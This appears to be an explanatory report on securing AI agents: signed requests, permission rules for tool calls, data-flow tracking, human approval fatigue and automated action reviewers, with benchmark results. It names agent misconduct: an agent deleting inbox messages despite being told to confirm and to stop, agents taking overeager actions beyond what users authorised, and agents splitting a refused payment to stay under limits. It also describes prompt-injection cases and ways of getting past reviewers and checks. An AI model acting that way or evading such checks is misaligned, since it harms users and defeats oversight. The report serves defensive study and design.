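Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, examined a request from ChatGPT Agent. Its User-Agent header identified the browser as Chrome, and only the signature headers pointed to chatgpt.com. The signature covered the site, the type of request, the path to the page and the directory's location, and was valid for one hour. Anyone who copied the request could have reused it only for that page and within that hour. The request also contained a one-time code, which lets a site detect a repeated request.

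The draft standard allows a signature to cover only the site's name and the directory. Such a signature works for any page on the site until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend a maximum lifetime of 24 hours.

A signature can also leave out details that matter for payments. Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek, who built a signature check, note that the signed path excludes the query, the part of a web address after the question mark. Form contents are usually sent in the body of the request, which the signature protects only if the software also signs a digest (a short fingerprint) of the body. Without a signed digest, someone who controls a server between the agent and the bank's application could change €200 to €20,000, and the signature would still be valid.

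### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the named directory signed the covered parts of the request, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

If the fraudulent PDF deceives the invoice agent, the agent's software will still sign the payment request, and the bank will see a valid signature on a payment that no employee wanted. Similarly, a signature could have shown the gym which service sent the request to remove a customer from its waiting list, but not that the assistant's user had never approved the removal. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, an entry in a public directory, classifies the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does. A site may therefore receive requests from thousands of people under one identity.

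A missing signature proves even less, since most web requests have none. The system works for honest operators that want sites to recognise them, but a dishonest operator can send unsigned requests or move to a new address. A site can therefore use signatures to admit agents it trusts, but blocking an address will not keep out a determined attacker.

The draft also lacks a way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the directory, but sites may keep accepting it until they refresh their saved copies of the directory. The draft's sample directory allows sites to keep a copy for a day.

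### Changes since the Index closed

ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the Index that signed its requests. Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth* reports that Manus, also in the Index, now does so too, though Fingerprint sells bot detection and has an interest in the method's success. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft may still change.

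The agents have changed faster than the standard. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced a new agent, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now states that the older ChatGPT Agent is no longer available and directs its users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI also planned to shut down its Atlas browser on 9 August, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. Two of the Index's 30 entries therefore describe products that OpenAI has withdrawn or scheduled for closure, including one of the few with its own system card. Some agents have newer documentation, such as the appendix on dots that OpenAI added to its GPT-6 Astra card in September.

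ChatGPT Work's cloud browser kept its predecessor's identity. Its signed requests refer to the same directory at chatgpt.com, and Akamai, a company that filters web traffic, still lists the browser as "ChatGPT Agent". Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys and directories for agents they want sites to tell apart.

The browser's powers under that identity have also changed. An early version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* stated that the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments at launch. A later version omits this limit and encourages sites to let the browser through sign-in and checkout. A shop that approved the signature under the earlier conditions would need to review its rules, because the signature does not show the change.

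## Permission rules for tool calls

An agent card describes the agent as a whole, while a *permission rule* determines whether one proposed tool call runs, stops or waits for approval.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) explains why the tool call is a good place for a check. An agent affects the outside world through its tools, so a check on every tool call covers every payment, email and deletion. Tool calls also have a fixed format, unlike the model's free-text reasoning, so ordinary software can compare an amount with a limit and get the same answer every time. Because this software runs outside the model, the limit still holds when hidden text in a PDF has misled the model. The check doesn't cover what the agent writes to its user, such as wrongly telling an employee that an invoice is paid, because that involves no tool call.

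### A payment policy for the invoice agent

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, write the decision as a function with three possible outcomes. In simplified notation:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) = allow, ask or deny

The state is the information the software has at that moment, such as how much the agent has already paid today. The policy is a list of rules. Each rule has conditions on the tool, the arguments and the state, and an outcome that applies if all the conditions hold. The outcome "ask" pauses the call until a person, or in some products a second model, approves or rejects it.

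The policy also needs an outcome for calls that match no rule. Under *default denial*, the software blocks them, so if the company forgets a rule, legitimate work stops and somebody complains. A forgotten rule is harder to detect if unmatched calls run by default, because it lets an unwanted action through and perhaps nobody notices.

Suppose the company replaces its single €5,000 limit with a stricter policy. With a for the amount, s for the supplier and R for the company's register of suppliers, the rules for the payment tool are:

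- Allow if s is in R and 0 < a ≤ 500.
- Ask a manager if s is in R and 500 < a ≤ 5,000.
- Deny everything else.

| Proposed payment | Supplier in register? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| €320 to the paper supplier | Yes | Allow |
| €2,400 to the caterer | Yes | Ask |
| €7,500 to the landlord | Yes | Deny |
| €320 to the account in the fraudulent PDF | No | Deny |

The software stops the last payment without detecting the fraud. It would also block payments to an honest new supplier until somebody added the supplier to the register. The agent must not be able to edit the register, because hidden text could then cause it to add the fraudster's account and then pay it.

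### Which rule applies first

The three payment rules never overlap, but rules in longer policies usually do, and products resolve the overlap differently. Progent applies its "forbid" rules before its "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. According to Anthropic's documentation, the coding agent Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Docker's agent software uses the order deny, allow, ask.

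Suppose the company had instead written "allow payments up to €5,000" and "ask about payments above €500". The caterer's €2,400 matches both rules. Under Claude Code's order, a manager would be asked before the payment went out, but under Docker's it would go out without anyone being asked, because an "ask" rule doesn't override a matching "allow" rule.

In Claude Code, a narrow rule that allows a call doesn't override a broad rule that denies it. A company that wrote "deny all payments" and then "allow payments to listed suppliers up to €500" would block every payment. It should keep only the second rule and set the default to deny any payment that no rule allows. Explicit denials work better for exceptions. If a supplier reports that someone has broken into its email, one deny rule can stop all payments to it, whatever the other rules allow. According to Anthropic's developer documentation,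 a deny rule applies even if the customer's own script has approved the call or Claude Code is running in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Agentao, a harness that Jin and colleagues built for agents on a user's own computer, applies rules in layers:

1. Deny any action on a fixed list of unsafe ones.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool that changes something.
3. Apply the denials set for this particular run.
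4. Apply the rules of the application that contains the agent, in the order in which they appear.
5. Apply the rules of the current mode, such as "plan" or "full access".
6. If nothing has matched, ask if the tool's entry requires confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

The early layers stop a careless "allow" in a later layer from overriding a denial. But the last step doesn't deny calls by default, so if a developer adds a payment tool and forgets to mark it as needing confirmation, and no earlier rule matches, Agentao runs the payment. Jin and colleagues say that the procedure blocks calls when authority is ambiguous, but their published procedure doesn't treat a missing mark as ambiguous.

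The Agentao paper illustrates the system with three cases but reports no measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how many attacks it stops or how much work it obstructs. In one case, an agent that answers customer support tickets may send a reply only if the tool call includes a confidence of at least 0.9. The model supplies that number itself, so a misled model can pass the check by giving a higher one. A payment limit doesn't have this weakness, because the bank pays the same amount that the software checks, and a model that understated the amount would pay less.

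### Adding a running total

Under the company's policy, the agent can make twenty payments of €499 to listed suppliers. The policy allows each payment, so €9,980 can leave the account without a manager seeing any of the payments. This could happen if a dishonest supplier splits a bill or if the agent retries a payment after an error.

The message an agent receives after a denial can make it more likely to split the refused action into smaller ones. Progent's standard message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. After a refusal to pay the landlord €7,500, an agent could follow this advice by making fifteen payments of €500. Agentao's message tells the model not to attempt the refused action by other means, but the model can ignore it.

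A running total stops the splitting. Let T be the sum of the agent's automatic payments in the past 24 hours, and change the first two rules to:

- Allow if s is in R, 0 < a ≤ 500 and T + a ≤ 2,000.
- Ask a manager if s is in R, 0 < a ≤ 5,000 and the first rule doesn't apply.

Payments up to €500 now go to a manager if they would take T over the daily limit. Four payments of €499 bring T to €1,996, and a fifth would bring it to €2,495, so the fifth needs approval. Over 20 working days the agent could still pay out €39,920 without approval, so the company may want a monthly limit too. A low daily limit, however, would send managers requests every day. With 400 invoices a month, the company gets about 20 per working day, and if they average €150, an ordinary day's payments come to €3,000.

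The total also has to be correct when several calls arrive together. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes stale authorisation, in which another operation changes the total between the check and the action. Suppose T is €1,600 and the agent proposes two payments of €300 at once. Each check calculates a new total of €1,900 and allows the payment, but the two payments together bring the total to €2,200. One remedy is to reserve the €300 as part of the check and release it if the payment fails. Agents that use the same bank account need to share one total.

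### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A running total is one example of a rule that depends on past actions. *Sapien* (2026) gives another, for a user who tells an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. Nobody can write the recipient and amount into a rule in advance, because the agent learns them only by reading the account's transactions. A rule about the sequence of calls can still be exact. The agent must first list the transactions, and may then send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear in last week's transactions.

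*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies into four classes by what the check has to know.

| Class | What the check needs | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The current call | The amount is at most €500 |
| Relational | Data from earlier in the task | The supplier matches the order that the agent read |
| Metric | How long ago something happened | A manager approved the order within the past week |
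| Content-semantic | The meaning of free text | An email to a supplier makes no promise of early payment |

The monitors in that work don't cover the last class, because comparing fields can't determine what is promised in an email. Calculating the running total requires records from outside the task, because the agent may have made earlier payments in another conversation.

### Progent's policies for each task

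A fixed policy has to permit everything the agent might need, so a payment tool stays available even when an employee only asks a question. Progent generates a narrower policy for each task.

Each Progent rule consists of an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments and a fallback. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match a pattern of text, and combine these with "and", "or" and "not". The fallback determines what follows a refusal: the agent stops, the user decides, or the agent gets an error message. The company's original first rule would look roughly like this:

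allow pay_invoice when amount ≤ 500 and supplier in [list of suppliers]

The conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, so this language cannot express the running total. A company can add fixed rules that apply to every task and take priority over the task's own policy. For the rest, Progent works as follows:

1. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside.
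2. Software checks each proposed call against the policy.
3. After a call, the language model decides whether the result might justify a new policy. It doesn't see the result at this point, so hidden text in the result can't affect the decision.
4. If an update might be justified, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If none exists, the new policy takes effect. Otherwise the change needs approval.

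If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an automatic change from P to P′ must satisfy A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement*. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink or stay the same.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The next policy adds tools for reading email and posting to Slack, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy restricts Slack messages to that name. This change narrows the agent's permissions, so it doesn't need approval. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction misleads the model that writes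 the policies, adding permission to send email would expand the policy, and the approver can refuse it.

The legitimate to-do list and the malicious instruction both arrive by email, and the solver can't distinguish them. It only ensures that a change that adds permissions goes to an approver. A change that removes permissions can be harmful too. Suppose the policy allows the invoice agent to pay the paper supplier up to €500, and the supplier sends a PDF billing €480 for an order worth €320. The new policy might then allow only a payment of exactly €480. The solver would accept this change because it only removes permissions, and the company would overpay by €160.

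### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). In AgentDojo, agents do banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. ASB has ten scenarios with similar attacks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which also wrote the policies.

| Benchmark | Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
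|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy only, without updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Policies written by the language model | 3.9% |
| ASB | Rules written by people | 0% |

On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools without considering their arguments, let more attacks through on AgentDojo, and the agent completed fewer tasks with it than with Progent. With other models in the agent, Progent left the number of completed tasks unchanged or slightly lower when there was no attack, and raised it under attack.

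Progent's main guarantee contributed nothing to the 1.0% figure. The test simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver never withheld a permission from the agent. The result mostly shows that GPT-4o was good at writing narrow policies. Attackers who know about Progent can aim their hidden text at the model that writes the policies. Three such attacks raised the success rate only slightly, though a determined attacker would try more. With careful approval, the guarantee would add protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A person would have few expansions to review, since they made up only 6% of policy updates. The 0% figure for human review is a best case because it assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who refuses malicious recipients.

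The benefit is smaller in absolute terms for models that resist attacks better. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for an agent using Claude Sonnet 4. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel instead of another, since Progent isn't designed to stop them.

### PolicyGuide and skipped steps

An agent can break a company's policy by skipping a required step, even if it makes no forbidden call. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, studied customer service agents, which may have to identify a customer, diagnose a fault, give an instruction and verify the result, in that order. Much of this happens in conversation. A check that runs only when the agent tries to change an account is too late to prevent a mistake in the diagnosis, and in some conversations it never runs because the agent never tries to make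 such a change.

PolicyGuide turns the written policy into a workflow graph, a map of the required steps and the permitted routes between them. After each user message, a second language model compares the conversation with the graph, finds the first step the agent hasn't completed, and prompts the agent to complete it. Software outside both models stores the agent's position in the graph.

Kang and colleagues tested this with GPT 5.4 on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They compared it with an unguarded agent and with PolicyGuard, their earlier system, which examines the whole conversation but only when the agent proposes a change. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

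| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |
| Average | 41.6% | 46.2% | 61.6% |

The large gain was in telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with about 5% in the airline policy and 4% in the retail one. The retail gains were not statistically significant. On a subset of telecom tasks, Kang and colleagues also measured how often the agent reached the right outcome and took every required step in order. It did so in 17.5% of attempts without a guard, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. Giving the graph to the agent itself, without the second model, helped much less, and it didn't help at all on tasks that required a change to an account.

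PolicyGuide advises more than it blocks. It stops the first unauthorised change after a user's message, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it. If the second model fails, the agent carries on. On the airline tasks where the agent should refuse a request, it got all four attempts right on 100% of tasks with PolicyGuard and 91.7% with PolicyGuide. On a separate set of airline tasks, users who lied about what they were entitled to got a forbidden change in 20.0% of attempts without a guard, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

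The company with the invoice agent could combine the two approaches. A workflow would remind the agent to match each invoice to an order and a delivery note, and payments would have a fixed limit that no reminder could override. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation, or $160 a month for 400 invoices if each takes one conversation.

### Permitted actions with a wrong purpose

If a listed supplier bills €480 for paper that never arrived, the agent can pay without breaking any rule on amounts or suppliers. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. The same limit applies to any rule that checks only the tool and its arguments.

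Rules that depend on the agent's earlier steps reduce the problem. The company could allow a payment only after the agent has found a matching order and delivery note in the company's files. The supplier would then need a false delivery note as well. The email tool is harder to restrict this way. An agent that may write to suppliers can tell one what another charges, and a rule on the recipient's address wouldn't prevent it.

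### Tracking untrusted data

Rules on single calls also miss where a value came from. An account number looks the same to the software whether the agent copied it from the company's register or from a stranger's PDF. Several systems therefore keep track of the origin of data. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, divide the agent in two. A trusted agent can use all the tools but doesn't read outside text, and an untrusted agent reads outside text but by default has no tools. For an invoice, this would work as follows:

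1. The trusted agent calls the tool that reads the PDF. Software stores the text and gives the agent only a label, such as "#DATA0".
2. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent to find the amount and the account number in #DATA0.
3. The answers come back as two more labels.
4. The trusted agent proposes a payment with these labels as arguments. The software finds that untrusted data is about to determine a privileged action, shows the user the values and their source, and asks whether to continue.

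The hidden line in the PDF never reaches the agent that can make payments. Kim and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and that the share of tasks completed securely rose from 27.84% for an ordinary agent to 55.67%. The other 44.33% are therefore tasks that the agent didn't complete.

Every invoice comes from outside, so this design could produce an alert for each of the company's 400 monthly payments. The user can mark a source as always trusted, but then a fraudulent PDF from that source would also get through. A better solution is to take the account from the supplier register and the amount from the company's own order, and to use the PDF only to find the right order. A fraudster could then still influence which order the agent pays and when, but not where the money goes or how much is paid.

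Tracking is difficult because language models reword what they read. Older security tools follow an exact value through a program's memory. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that an agent may summarise or translate a stranger's text, or let it influence the choice of the next tool without copying a word. Kim and colleagues cautiously treat everything the untrusted agent produces as coming from everything it has read, which avoids missed connections but produces more alerts.

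*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two other systems that track data differently. CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the data it handles, which limits how much outside text can influence what the agent does next. Fides labels data for confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces those labels as the agent runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that such guarantees hold only where data is tracked, and that designers often relax the tracking to keep a system usable. The invoice agent's notes on suppliers are a likely gap, because a false account number could lose its label when the agent copies it there.

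### Command lines and mouse clicks

Permission rules work best when each tool does one thing. A command line lets an agent run almost any program on a computer, so a single tool can read, change, send and delete data. Products try to separate these actions by matching the text of the command. A sample configuration in lecture slides from UT Austin lets Claude Code check a project's status without asking, requires approval before it uploads changes, and forbids commands that begin by requesting administrator rights. But a different command can often achieve the same result, so a list of forbidden commands is never complete.

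A rule on one tool may also leave the same action possible through another. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the agent can reach the same files through its built-in file tools and through the command line, and a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. If the invoice agent had a command line, denying it the deletion tool would not protect the company's files. The company can leave out the command line, since paying invoices doesn't require one. A coding agent does need one, but a sandbox enforced by the operating system can restrict which files and networks its commands reach.

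Agents that operate a screen raise a similar difficulty, because a rule that allows a click at a certain position is useless if that position could hold either "Cancel" or "Pay". Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where a payment is recognisable whatever the agent clicked. It relies on website developers to explain what those messages do.

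### Writing and testing the policy

People who write permission rules for an agent have to anticipate the tasks users will describe to it, and a policy that allows for all of those tasks may be too permissive for most of them. A language model can write the rules instead, but it may misread a vague request. Kang and colleagues had GPT 5.4 generate their workflow graphs once for each domain, then checked the graphs by hand against the written policy. They warn that a generated workflow can reproduce mistakes in the original policy or add restrictions that nobody intended.

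The invoice agent does one kind of work, so its company can write the payment rules by hand and leave only the narrower limits for each task to a model. Before turning the rules on, the company can run the past three months of payments through them and count how many would have been allowed, sent to a manager or refused. It should add cases the records may lack, such as a payment of exactly €500, a negative amount and twenty payments in a row. If someone later edits the policy, a solver like Progent's can check whether the new version allows any payment that the old one did not.

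## Human approval and automated review of actions

The invoice agent's policy requires a manager to approve a €2,400 payment to the caterer. This protects the company only if the manager decides well. The policy also lets the agent pay a listed supplier €320 even when an employee only asked what the company owed. To catch this, a person or a second model has to compare the action with the request.

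### Three ways to supervise an action

A company can have a person approve each action, or watch the agent and stop it when something looks wrong. It can also leave the decision to an *automated reviewer*, a second model that judges whether a proposed action fits the user's request and the rules.

| | Person approves each action | Person watches and can stop the agent | Automated reviewer decides |
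|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | One proposed action, often just the tool and its arguments | A running record of the agent's work | The proposed call, the user's request, the rules and sometimes the conversation |
| Time to decide | As long as the person likes, while the agent waits | Until the next action runs | Usually seconds |
| Can the action be undone? | It hasn't happened yet, so a refusal leaves nothing to undo | Only if the action is reversible | A blocked call leaves nothing to undo, but a wrongly approved one runs at once |

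*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two forms of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. With user confirmation, the person accepts or refuses the action as it stands. With return of control, the person can change it first, so a manager who had agreed a discount with the caterer could lower the payment to €2,200. Many products require approval only for certain actions. Google's connections for outside agents require confirmation before an agent sends an email, changes who can see a file or makes bulk edits, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026).

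An approval prompt may leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. "Pay €2,400 to the caterer?" doesn't tell the manager whether the caterer delivered the food. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A better payment prompt would include the order and the delivery note. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts could also show whether the user can recover from the action.

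A person who monitors an agent without approving its actions first has to notice a problem in time to stop it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A stop button therefore has to work outside the model, for example by cutting off the agent's access, though this won't reverse a payment that has already left the bank.

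### How oversight changes with experience

As Claude Code users gain experience, they tend to shift from approving the agent's actions to watching it work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, users did so over 40% of the time. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, up from about 5%.

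Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. But interruptions are a loose measure of safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. In Anthropic's data from business customers and developers, 87% of tool calls on simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones.

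### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. These rates don't prove fatigue, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands.

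Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a test coding environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). About 17% of testers refused when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

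The testers had none of their own work at stake, so developers might be more careful with their own code. But the testers knew they were under evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was making automated review the default.

These testers would have added little to the automated reviewer. They refused 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. If the testers' failures had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16.

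Yan found that people were considerably better at refusing actions. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
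| Model screens actions and passes doubtful ones to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Person sets standing rules in advance | About 40% | 10.9 |

Yan's participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers. The descriptions were in plain language, the study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In each group, at least 84% of the people asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, probably because they were glad of the help.

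The screening model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants for approval, so they ran only when a person approved them. People who set standing rules mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules), then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. They approved more of these actions than people who saw all 18 prompts, so reducing the number of prompts does not by itself make people more careful.

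Fatigue also leads people to turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. About 43% of users of the command-line version had a rule letting the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. In the study of file incidents, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, more than twice as many as uninformative prompts did.

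People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users probably reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach, but the rejections show that they read the plans. The invoice company could similarly give its manager one weekly payment schedule to approve, with unusual items at the top, instead of a prompt for each payment.

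### Automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex

By November, automated review was the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes how this "auto mode" handles a proposed action:

1. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without review.
2. For everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, the reviewer gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
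3. If the quick check flags the action, the reviewer reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. If no person is available, the program ends.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain hidden instructions. Without these, the reviewer, like a rule that checks a single call, can't determine where an account number came from.

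| Error | Sample | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, when one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

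Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded in 720 attempts against its models in auto mode, which includes automated review. The review accounted for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Review made a bigger difference in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automated review. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

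Codex applies review only when the agent tries to act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The agent found another way in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

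The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security, since testers misled it into approving commands. A model that hid its intentions could also make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

When the automated reviewer wrongly blocks an action, a user can overrule it. OpenAI limits this approval to one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too. The limit keeps an agent from using approval of one action to carry out another.

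### Google's semantic governance policies

In November 2026 Google was offering a preview of a similar check for companies' own agents, which it calls *semantic governance policies*. A company writes rules in plain English, and a language model applies them to each proposed tool call. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes four steps:

1. **Identification.** The agent's requests carry a token that shows which agent sent them.
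2. **Interception.** When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway holds the response. It looks up the rules for that agent and sends them to the policy engine, together with the proposed call and the chat history.
3. **Evaluation.** A language model in the engine checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it obeys the company's rules. The call has to pass both checks, though a company can turn off the one on the user's request.
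4. **Enforcement.** If the call passes, the agent receives the response unchanged. If it fails, the engine replaces the call with a denial message, so the agent has nothing to run.

The Help Net Security article *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The example's single rule restricts quarterly results to the company's own addresses until the earnings release, however urgent the request or senior the person asking.

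| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allow | Fits the request and the rule |
| Email them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Deny | Breaks the rule |
| Delete the drafts in a folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | Deny | The user never asked for it |

Ordinary software could check the email addresses, but it would probably miss quarterly results that the agent had reworded. The company had no rule about deleting drafts, so the deletion shows why checking the request is useful.

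Google warns that verdicts may vary because a language model makes them, and recommends a trial in "dry run" mode before enforcement. The model also has access only to the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. If the agent's instructions don't include the date of the earnings release, the model can't determine whether the ban still applies.

Because the engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them, Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires agents to call their models without streaming. A developer who later turned on streaming to make a chat feel faster could bypass the check without changing any rule, so a company should test for this after each update.

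Google suggests using the policies for limits on amounts too, such as refunds of $80 or less. Fixed rules are more reliable for this.

### False alarms when harmful calls are rare

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms if harmful calls are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are harmful, and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9 of the 10 harmful calls and flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only 9 of its roughly 109 alerts are real.

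The share of alerts that are real is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of calls that are harmful, c the share of harmful calls the reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless calls it flags. Here this is about 8%.

The person who reads the alerts therefore sees about eleven false alarms for every real one. Dismissing every alert unread would be right 92% of the time, so the habit is easy to form. If that person wrongly releases 3 of the 9 harmful calls that the automated reviewer caught, 4 of the original 10 go ahead, counting the one the reviewer missed.

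Applying Anthropic's error rates for overeager actions to the same 10,000 calls shows why the company added a slower stage. The figures are only illustrative because the rates come from coding and were measured on separate samples.

| Reviewer | Alerts | Harmful calls caught | Harmful calls missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 109 | 9 | 1 | 8% |
| Anthropic's quick check alone | 858 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 1% |
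| Both of Anthropic's stages | 48 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17% |

The slower stage misses one more harmful call but spares the reviewer about 810 alerts, which can make it the safer choice. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled reviewer fatigue, without observing real reviewers, and found that sending a tiring reviewer more actions can make oversight less safe.

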